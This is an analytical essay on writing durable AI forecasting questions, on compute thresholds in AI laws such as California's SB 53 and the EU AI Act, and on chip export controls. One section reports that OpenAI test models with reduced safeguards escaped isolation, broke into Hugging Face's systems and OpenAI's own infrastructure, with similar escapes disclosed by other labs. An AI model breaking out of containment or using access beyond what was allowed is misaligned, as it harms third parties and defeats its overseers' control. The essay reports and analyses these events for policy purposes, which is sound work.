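The next year's answer depended on rules about data and tools. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the June 2023 score as 69.6 percent. The same researchers had a way of choosing among solutions that added about ten points, but it used training data that the rules excluded. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3 percent with a tool for running code, and readers disagreed about whether such a result would count on Metaculus. There was a rule against calculators, but it was in a comment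 from early 2022. The rule matters because a model that can run code can try a thousand candidate answers without understanding the problem.

### One question, four tests

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has a much broader target than school mathematics. Its proxy is a set of four tests, and a single unified system has to pass them all.

| Test | Requirement | What has happened |
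|---|---|---|
| Turing test (passing as human in conversation) | Reliably meet the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | The contest has ended. GPT-4.5 passed a much shorter test in 2025 |
| Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 90 percent on a robust version | Credited to GPT-3, though this depends on the version |
| SAT mathematics | 75th percentile, working from images, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Credited to GPT-4, but outsiders can't check the training data |
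| The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Still outstanding in February 2026 |

The credits come from Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he considered three of the four tests passed. This is generous, because three different models passed them and the question requires one system. A newer model could presumably pass all three, but somebody would have to show it.

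The Turing test is the hardest part to settle. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, four judges each questioned every program for 25 minutes alongside a human, and a program had to fool at least two of them to win silver. Even if a program imitated a human so well that the judges could only guess, it would have a 5 in 16 (31 percent) chance of fooling fewer than two. The organisers held the 2019 contest without judges and then stopped running it.

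In the 2025 study, participants identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, but a trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* pointed out that the conversations lasted only five minutes. A judge with more time could also expose most commercial chatbots by asking for something they refuse to provide, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Passing the test may therefore depend on whether a company wants to build a model that pretends to be human.

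Metaculus users have tried to forecast this part separately. The question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as ambiguous in March 2025. A more popular question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed with forecasters at 60 percent and was still unresolved in December 2024.

Whether an AI model beats Montezuma's Revenge may now depend on whether anyone tries it, rather than on what models can do. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 and that a Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June. Unlike those games, Montezuma's Revenge punishes small errors of timing, so these results don't prove that a model would pass. Even if one could, few companies have much reason to run an old Atari game under a 100-hour limit and publish the result.

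In July 2025 the median forecast for the whole bundle was 2 May 2027. By late October it was 17 October 2027, according to the page that credits Anthony as the question's author. The forecast had moved more than five months later in about three months, while models kept improving. Some forecasters may have become more sceptical about AI, and others may have noticed how hard the rules would be to satisfy, but we can't tell which from the date alone. The question can stay open until 2200.

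### How common the trouble is

Writers of AI forecasting questions have catalogued the ways they fail:

- A term such as "AGI" has several meanings.
- The rules leave out a likely case. Speech-recognition software might beat people at transcribing business meetings but lose to them everywhere else.
- An event meets the wording but not the intention. A government might "nationalise an AI lab" by taking over a car maker that has a small self-driving research group.
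- An irrelevant cause decides the answer. A superhuman player of the game Angry Birds may never appear because nobody bothers to build one.
- The number is badly chosen. The date when AI can do 100 percent of jobs may be decades after the date for 99 percent, because of a few odd occupations.
- The scoring rewards a dishonest answer. Nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting the end of the world.

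The 100-trillion-parameter recommender system fits the third description, and the Loebner Prize fits the fourth. All six faults can be present when a question opens, so a careful reviewer can look for them then. Drift needs a separate check, because a question can pass this review and still lose its meaning two years later.

Nobody has measured how many AI questions have such faults. Jacob Pfau, a researcher on AISI's alignment team, guesses that a third of those on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold are ambiguous enough to shift his probability by more than 10 percent. He guesses under 5 percent for Polymarket, whose markets cover many subjects. His main example is that most benchmark questions don't specify whether a model may vote over many attempts or search the web. These estimates are one person's impressions, but the MATH forecast shows how much those two details can matter.

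Forecasters do reasonably well on the AI questions that get an answer. Metaculus scored its community's forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI with the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. The community scored 0.207, which is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get on events that each have a 29 percent chance. On 88 questions with numerical answers, a similar score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the whole range.

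This record can't include questions that never got an answer. It also can't be used to detect drift, because a forecaster who reads the rules closely may accurately predict a meaningless answer. This happened with the 100-trillion-parameter question.

Forecasting platforms annul some questions, cancelling them without a winner. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built in which some AI agents write questions and others reject the weak ones. The system kept 1,499 of 14,073 drafts. A human expert checked 100 of the questions it kept and found that three needed annulment. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9 percent, compared with about 8 percent historically on Metaculus. Their 95 percent interval runs from 1.1 to 8.4 percent, so the system's true rate could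 be the same as Metaculus's.

In all three annulled cases, the data source had failed. A US government shutdown stopped one source from collecting data, and the other two had never published the figures the questions needed. The questions in the set ran for about three months at most, and few concerned technology, so long-running AI questions probably fail more often. The software that resolved the questions missed two of the three annulled cases, so a platform that relied on it alone would have had a low annulment rate partly because it overlooked bad questions.

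Even a few disputes can distort a forecast. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is still harmful* rejects the view that a dispute rate of 5 percent is acceptable, and a calculation supports this for unlikely events. Suppose an event has a 2 percent chance, but 5 percent of such questions end in a dispute that could go either way. The right forecast is then

0.95 × 2 percent + 0.05 × 50 percent = 4.4 percent

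More than half of that number comes from the risk of a dispute, so a reader who took it as the chance of the event would overestimate the danger by a factor of two.

### Naming the test conditions

The simplest remedy is to state the benchmark's version, the harness, the permitted tools and the budget. In September 2026, the question "Has any AI scored 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3?" would have had two defensible answers. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score with OpenAI's adapter but reports 62.7 percent for the same model in the benchmark's standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write.

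The reasoning effort setting also affected scores, but mostly in the standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. With the adapter, they stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. The adapter also cost less at every setting, so specifying only a spending limit would not have distinguished the two results.

ARC Prize now publishes separately labeled scores for the standard harness and the provider's harness, so question writers can easily specify which one they mean. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies. A forecaster interested in practical use should probably choose the provider's harness, which is closer to what customers get.

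Exact conditions also become outdated. A harness from 2026 may prevent a 2029 model from using its memory properly, and the question would then measure how well new models work with old software. *Hurtling through 2026* scores a forecast that avoids this by limiting how much the harness can help, since such a limit can remain useful after any particular piece of software is obsolete. The forecast gave an 80 percent chance that AI would still not play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and a general harness that helps no more than one already in public use.

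In that forecast, "as well as" could refer to hours, steps or cost, and each measure might give a different date. The author counts the forecast as wrong because Fable's playing time was close to a child's. But Opus 4.7 took about 112,000 steps over several months to finish its game.

### Sources that change or disappear

A question should name the source that decides it and a backup in case the first stops publishing. It also needs a rule for corrections. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score on the computer-use test OSWorld was first given as 66.3 percent and later changed to 72.6. The answer to a question with a 70 percent threshold would have changed from No to Yes. The writer can accept the first published figure or allow corrections for, say, 30 days, as long as forecasters know the rule in advance.

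Some question writers use a source's last published value to resolve the question if the source is discontinued. The question then always gets an answer, but the answer can be worthless. If other developers followed OpenAI in dropping SWE-bench Verified, a question about reaching 90 percent on it by 2028 would resolve No, however good the models became. Naming a second source as a backup is better, provided it tests models under similar conditions. If it uses a different harness, switching can change the score by more than a year of progress would.

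### Expert panels

Some questions have no published source to resolve them. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had asked whether a program that learned only by playing itself would reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello by 2020. DeepMind's methods could almost certainly have done it by then, but if nobody built the program, the question read literally resolves to No. A panel of experts can instead judge whether a competent team could have done it with 2020 technology, which is what the forecaster wanted to know.

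The judge's task needs limits, because almost anything is possible with enough effort. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* is a good example. If no published test settles the matter, the market resolves to its creator's probability that existing AI could out-forecast the community with four months of one engineer's time. The creator also promised not to trade in the market.

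When a question depends on someone's judgment, traders have to predict the judge as well as the technology. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* depended on two people, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Traders debated whether the two would accept a model that was released after the contest and solved that year's problems without having seen them. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one potential trader refused to take part because the market relied on unnamed "industry experts", who might be biased.

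A panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right about 90 percent of the time. With five judges, this rises to 94 percent. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistake, which is likely if they work for similar companies or read the same commentators. A panel also takes more time. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes on average to resolve an ordinary question, and a judgement about what AI could have done would take far longer. The writer of a question that runs ten years also has to name replacement judges and decide who will pay them.

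### Indexes and bundles

An index such as the ECI can outlast its individual tests, but its scores change when Epoch AI adds data. Question writers can reduce this problem by comparing two models in the same edition of the index. "Will any model score at least 20 points more than GPT-6 Astra?" is safer than a fixed threshold of 189, because an error that raises every recent model's score by two points cancels out. The comparison doesn't help if the whole scale stretches, so the question should also state which edition counts.

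Several tests can also protect against a fault in one of them, depending on how the question combines them. The weakly general AI question requires all four. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being met and verified by some date, the chance for all four would be

0.8⁴ ≈ 41 percent

A requirement of any three would have an 82 percent chance of being met, and it could still be met without the Loebner Prize. But a system could then skip the most important ability, and the writer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

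Separate questions keep more information than one bundled question. Epoch AI's review compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results on several benchmarks. Forecasters expected 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was 80.9, and 62 percent on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where it was 82. On FrontierMath they expected 40 percent and the result was 40.7. A single average would have hidden that they underestimated progress in cybersecurity. But forecasters have limited time, so they may give each of ten questions less careful attention than they would give one.

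### Effects in the world and conditional questions

A forecaster who cares about the economy can ask about revenue, employment or hours of work instead of test scores. Better models won't soon reach a ceiling on these measures, and developers can't train on them. But the measures depend on many things besides a model's ability. For example, companies may be slow to adopt a capable model, or its price may fall so fast that revenue hardly grows.

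They can also be harder to measure than they look. Estimates of AI companies' annual revenue at the end of 2024 included $4.5 billion and $6.4 billion. A year later the figure was about $30.5 billion. A question about whether revenue would grow fivefold would resolve Yes from the lower starting figure and No from the higher one. The writer should give the threshold in dollars and name who will measure the revenue.

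Conditional questions address the risk that nobody runs a test. "If an independent laboratory tests a model on Montezuma's Revenge before 2028, will it explore all 24 rooms?" separates the model's ability from laboratories' willingness to test it. But if the condition is never met, the platform has to annul the question. Metaculus' *Will a 'Turing Test' for plant-based meat be passed* (2021) depended on somebody running that test, and the platform annulled it after 162 people made forecasts.

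A conditional forecast can also mislead when its condition is met. A company that suspects its model will fail has little reason to arrange a public test. If companies test only when they expect to succeed, the forecast will be higher than a typical model's chance of passing.

### A full rewrite

Suppose a forecaster starts with "When will an AI score 90% on benchmark X?", where X is a hypothetical benchmark of 200 software repairs that would each take an experienced engineer about a day. The first step is to write down the target, which here is when people can hand such repairs to AI at an ordinary price.

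The original wording has a fault even if nothing about AI changes. Imagine a model with an 88 percent chance of solving each task. It has a little over a one-in-five chance of scoring 90 percent or more in a single run. If its developer makes ten runs and publishes the best, the chance is about 90 percent. A lasting version needs to control this as well as later changes in technology:

1. Question: On what date will an independent evaluator first publish a result showing that an AI system meets the conditions below?
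2. Test: The system averages at least 90 percent over three complete runs of benchmark X, version 2, leaving out tasks that its maintainer had already declared faulty.
3. Confirmation: The same system scores at least 75 percent on 100 similar tasks written after its release.
4. System: Any design, size and training method is allowed, including several models working together. The public must be able to buy or download the system.
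5. Conditions: The system submits one answer per task. It may reason, vote and run code, but it can't see the hidden tests or search for published fixes. Any publicly documented harness is allowed if it contains no help written for particular tasks.
6. Budget: All computation for a task costs at most $50 at public prices, in 2026 dollars.
7. Source: The benchmark's maintainer decides. If it publishes no results for 12 months, a named independent evaluator takes over. Corrections count if they appear within 30 days.
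8. Successor: If both stop testing, a panel of five named people chooses a similar benchmark and converts the thresholds. If it can't, it judges whether a system on sale would meet the original conditions, and three votes are enough.
9. Panel: Members can't trade on the question or work for an AI developer. Each names a replacement, and they publish their reasons.
10. Intent: The question tracks when people can hand day-long software repairs to AI at an ordinary price. The panel uses this statement to settle unclear wording, but doesn't override clear wording.

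The budget and thresholds are illustrative. The table compares the two wordings under four changes.

| Change | Original wording | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| A sparse model does the same work with a tenth of the active parameters | Gives no credit for the lower cost | May resolve earlier, because $50 buys more computation |
| A distilled model scores 91 percent on X but 60 percent on new tasks | Yes | No |
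| A model scores 78 percent at $5 per task and 93 percent at $500 | Yes | No, until that performance costs $50 |
| The maintainer retires X when the record is 84 percent | May never resolve | Continues with a converted threshold |

Neither wording mentions parameters, so a mixture-of-experts design creates no ambiguity about how to count them. The design affects the rewritten question only through price, as it should, since price is part of the target. A limit in tokens would not have reflected the improvement. But with a limit in dollars, a company could bring the date forward by selling a model below cost.

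The distilled model fails because of its score on new tasks, not because it was trained on another model's answers. If it had scored 80 percent, the rewritten question would resolve Yes, even if its training had used very little compute. With 100 tasks, the typical sampling error near 75 percent is about 4 points, so a score of 60 is clearly too low, while a score of 73 would leave doubt. The new tasks are probably the most expensive part of the rewrite.

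With the hundredfold budget, the original wording correctly answers a different question. A score of 93 percent at $500 matters to someone who needs only one repair, or to a regulator worried about a single attack. The forecaster could publish a second question with a $5,000 limit, and the gap between the two dates would show how long an ability stays expensive after it first appears.

To replace a retired benchmark, the panel can use the logistic curve that underlies the ECI. A score of 90 percent means that a model's ability is 2.2 units above the difficulty of X. Suppose models that took both tests show that the new benchmark is 2 units harder. The same ability is then only 0.2 units above its difficulty, which gives a threshold of

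1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.2) ≈ 55 percent

This works if enough models have taken both tests and the tests measure the same skill. If only two models have taken both, a small error in one score could move the threshold by several points, and the panel may do better to judge the original conditions directly.

### Precise wording and faithful meaning

The rewrite replaces one sentence with ten clauses, any of which could produce an answer that most readers would call absurd. If each clause had an independent 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one absurd answer would be 18 percent.

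The headline question of a real-money market on Kalshi, an American exchange, was whether the government would forgive student debt. The detailed rules were clear, but they required a law or an executive order, and they stopped matching the headline when the government announced its debt relief by another route. Traders who had predicted the event correctly lost money, according to a reader's comment on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*.

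A loosely worded question leaves the hard decisions to the person who resolves it. The essay argues that a serious trader in a vague market would study the resolver's opinions instead of the event. The price would then reflect those opinions. This is worse for people who read forecasts than for those who make them, because readers seldom know who the resolver is or what that person thinks.

Another reader of the essay suggests writing the question, the method of resolution and the relationship between them as separate parts. The third part might say that the method's result is final, or that the method is only a guide and the question's intent takes priority. Under the first rule, Kalshi's traders would at least have known that the technicality would count. Under the second, they would have had to judge whether a resolver would accept the government's action as forgiveness.

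The rewrite uses intent only where the wording is unclear. Disputes can still arise because people disagree about what is clear. Worked examples help more than further definitions. A writer can publish five invented cases with their answers, including a model that succeeds only at $60 per task and one that its developer withdraws the next day. Forecasters can then see how the resolver would decide such cases before they make a forecast.

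Long rules also discourage people from asking questions or answering them. Metaculus moderators review each question before it opens, while Manifold lets anyone create a market in minutes and accepts that many will be vague. For a question that closes next month, one sentence and a named source are often enough, since models and benchmarks have little time to change. Longer rules are worth writing when a question runs for years or someone will base a decision on it.

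Even a careful writer will miss something and may want to amend the rules. The creator of the *AGI When?* market calls its criteria a draft that may change to match the spirit of the question better. Changing the criteria can improve the final answer, but early forecasts then refer to different rules from later ones, and a graph of the probability over time mixes the two. Opening a new question with the improved wording avoids this. If the old question stays open, the difference between the two forecasts shows how much the change in wording matters.

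## Compute thresholds in law and the models they miss

Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that most laws that define frontier models use training compute to do it. If a threshold turns out to be flawed, the legislature has to amend the statute, whereas a forecaster can replace a flawed question the same day.

### Four premises and Hooker's objections

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds from four premises:

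1. Training compute tracks a model's capabilities.
2. A model's capabilities track the risk it poses to society.
3. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and knows it before release.
4. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

They would use compute mainly as a first filter. A rule could also require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers could drop any that proved unnecessary.

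Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Against the first premise, she points out that small recent models often beat large older ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, an Abu Dhabi model released seven months earlier. By the usual shortcut, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama about 7 × 10^23, about a fifth as much.

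Heim and Koessler accepted that better methods weaken the link between compute and capability, but thought this might happen gradually. They also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler give two reasons for the second premise. Many capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, can do both good and harm. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure affects more people. Hooker replies that hardly any model in use in 2024 had reached 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at that level did not address whatever harm existing models were doing.

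Risk also depends on what a model is for. The US executive order of 2023 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that other rules can partly deal with specialised models, and that most AI regulation shouldn't depend on training compute. This works for a biology model, but not for a general-purpose model that becomes dangerous at 10^25 FLOP because its developer had better methods.

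The third premise has held up best. Hooker objects that operations are hard to count over a model's whole life, and the growth of later training stages has strengthened her objection. But the narrowest and broadest counting rules in the earlier ledger gave totals that differed by a factor of only 2.3. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a regulator who wants to act before training has few numbers to use besides compute.

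The fourth premise depends on the price of chips. At 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on an Nvidia H100. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed in its published costs, that costs $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $14 million. If the price of computation halved every two years, both figures would fall by three-quarters in four years, and a fixed threshold would apply to much smaller companies.

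Heim and Koessler's general reply is that Hooker misdescribes what these thresholds are for, since they only select models for a closer look. A closer look can correct the error of selecting a harmless model, but not the error of missing a dangerous one. Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous, and a threshold selects 20 models, including eight of the ten. Regulators examine the 12 harmless models unnecessarily and then clear them, but they never examine the two dangerous models below the threshold. Hooker's examples of small models that outperform large ones concern this second kind of error.

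### The main legal thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers had to report training plans, security measures and safety-test results | Signed in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra safety duties | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
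| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency and incident reporting, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois' frontier AI law | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting | Enacted by October 2026 |

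The three state laws have much in common. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison, groups them by their rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's law inspired the other two.

The European threshold is the only one in the table that works as a presumption. A company whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model's features make it safe. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. It can also change the threshold without new legislation, although the European Parliament and the member states can block the change.

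Two models from the earlier comparison show why the power to designate matters. On compute alone, the European presumption covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, which scored higher on MMLU. The Commission could still designate DeepSeek-V3. Both models are well below California's threshold, and no Californian official has the power to designate a model that falls below it.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), a review of a proposed ballot measure on AI companies. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model (the California Department of Technology reproduces the definitions). Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious incidents.

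A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue would avoid these heavier duties, however much compute it used.

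### How California's threshold became fixed

California's legislators first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. They expected the compute figure to need revision, so the bill would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, with the old ones in force until it did (ETO AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). The dollar amounts would have risen annually with inflation.

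Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

SB 53 also began with a way to keep a definition current. In an early version, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, the attorney general could change the definition of a "large developer" by regulation so that the law would keep up with technology. The same committee had passed the bill by ten votes to none, but its sponsors then narrowed it to satisfy opponents. A September 2025 analysis from the California State Assembly lists the changes:

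- They removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took foundation models below the compute threshold out of the bill.
- They dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030.

The first and third changes reinforce each other. The law did not cover models below 10^26 operations, so the threshold had to be right, but officials could no longer correct it.

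That leaves the Department of Technology's yearly review, which can only recommend changes to the legislature. For its first report, the department considered only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. That was nearly two months before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and six months before Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its recent models had used.

Even prompt legislation would be slow compared with the technology. If the legislature followed the department's first report with an ordinary bill, and a new definition took effect on 1 January 2028, the current definition would be 27 months old by then. At Epoch AI's best guess for the pace of efficiency gains, a developer could then match the original 10^26 FLOP models with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

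### The Hugging Face breach

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full extent of their hacking skills. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, but they got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

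When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a new way for companies and the public to report potential critical safety incidents (Governor of California, 2025). OpenAI disclosed a breach, but the law hadn't required it to. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

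Two conditions have to hold before a developer must report. The model has to be a frontier model, and the event has to be a "critical safety incident". The statute, which ETO AGORA reproduces, recognises four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
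- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law's definition of an incident was enough to exclude the breach. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions conduct of this type, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, but the breach isn't known to have injured anyone or caused damage on anything like the required scale. Only the fourth kind of incident, which requires deception by the model, could arguably cover the breach. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking rather than their honesty, so the exception for tests may not apply. But breaking out of a sealed environment doesn't necessarily involve deception,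 and the state evidently decided that the breach didn't qualify.

The compute threshold may also have excluded the breach, but establishing that would require knowing both models' training compute under California's counting rule. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model still in training in July might not have counted yet, even if the finished version later crossed the threshold.

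In November, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Governor Newsom had ordered in September. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's recommendations, which include broader incident reporting but no new compute threshold.

The compute threshold could still determine whether a future incident has to be reported. All four kinds of incident in SB 53 must involve a frontier model, so if an Anthropic model below the threshold escaped and somebody died, the law would not require a report.

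Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. It had the same compute threshold, so it could have missed the same models. But its incident rule covered events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face breach would have been much more likely to qualify under that rule.

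The gap is awkward for a law whose main purpose is to collect evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as relying on companies to manage their own risks and disclose what they find, so that legislators can write better rules later. They think California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In this case the state depended on OpenAI's willingness to publish an embarrassing story about itself. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, but other companies might not.

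### Proposals to amend the law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Its proposal would extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information.

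This wording closely fits what happened at Hugging Face, but it would leave out the same models' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, because OpenAI isn't a third party. It would also leave out an attack that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data. Because the proposal concerns frontier models, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would presumably remain outside the law whatever it did.

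The state's November recommendations go much further. They include independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and limit recursive self-improvement. Baseline safety standards would apply to all AI companies. If legislators took "all" literally, those standards would no longer depend on compute.

None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The legislature will probably consider the recommendations at about the same time as the Department of Technology's first report on the definitions.

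### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic had already proposed a lower threshold for federal law in June 2026, a month before the breach. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering developers that meet two conditions:

1. They develop models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
2. They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

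The spending test would cover the investor-funded laboratory that escapes SB 53's heavier duties. Anthropic also expected that dangerous models might need less compute in future, and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities could then make sense. The company presumably knew in June that many of its own models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If Congress had copied California's threshold, the federal law would not have covered them.

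Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked to the press in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described it in a post as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

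David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks argued that rich companies can absorb the cost of safety rules more easily, so the rules could protect them from smaller rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

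Sacks has a point if only the cost of compute is counted. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the earlier prices, which many start-ups can afford. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would add more than a third to that.

However, the framework's second condition would exempt most of those start-ups. For a company with $500 million in AI revenue, the same $5 million is 1 percent of revenue. The objection therefore depends on whether the bill keeps that condition or a similar one. Even if it does, more companies would cross a fixed dollar amount as the industry grew, so the amount would have to be raised regularly for the rule to cover only the largest.

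Sacks also said that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25. Four days later Anthropic disclosed that some of its frontier models had used less than 10^26, so they exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, if at all. A threshold just below Sacks's figure would burden the fewest companies, but it would miss these models, even though Anthropic is plainly one of the frontier companies he has in mind.

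Congress's choice would also affect California. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align any new definitions it recommends with those adopted in federal law, as far as this fits the statute's purposes. If Congress chose 10^25, the department would probably have to recommend that number too, and the state legislature would decide whether to accept it.

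## Designing legal triggers that survive technical change

In the 1990s, US export law limited sales of fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. Officials had to keep raising the speed threshold as ordinary computers reached it.

### Export controls on computers and chips

The rules measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in these countries. By 2002 the limit had risen to 190,000 MTOPS, more than doubling each year on average. Between those years, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a machine that the US government classed as a weapon.

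The president could change the licensing limit fairly quickly by regulation. In 1997 Congress also required exporters to notify the government before any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and changes to that figure could take effect only after 180 days. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

The US government took much longer to replace the unit in its computer export limits, MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), than to change the number. By the late 1990s, a buyer could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster that did a supercomputer's work, so a limit on single machines no longer restricted what the buyer could compute. In December 2000, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the system for controlling these exports was ineffective. But Congress had written MTOPS into the statute, and the Commerce Department did not replace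 the unit until 2006.

In October 2022 the department restricted exports of AI chips to China. The main rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on this measure:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later made a similar version of its H100, called the H800, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them.

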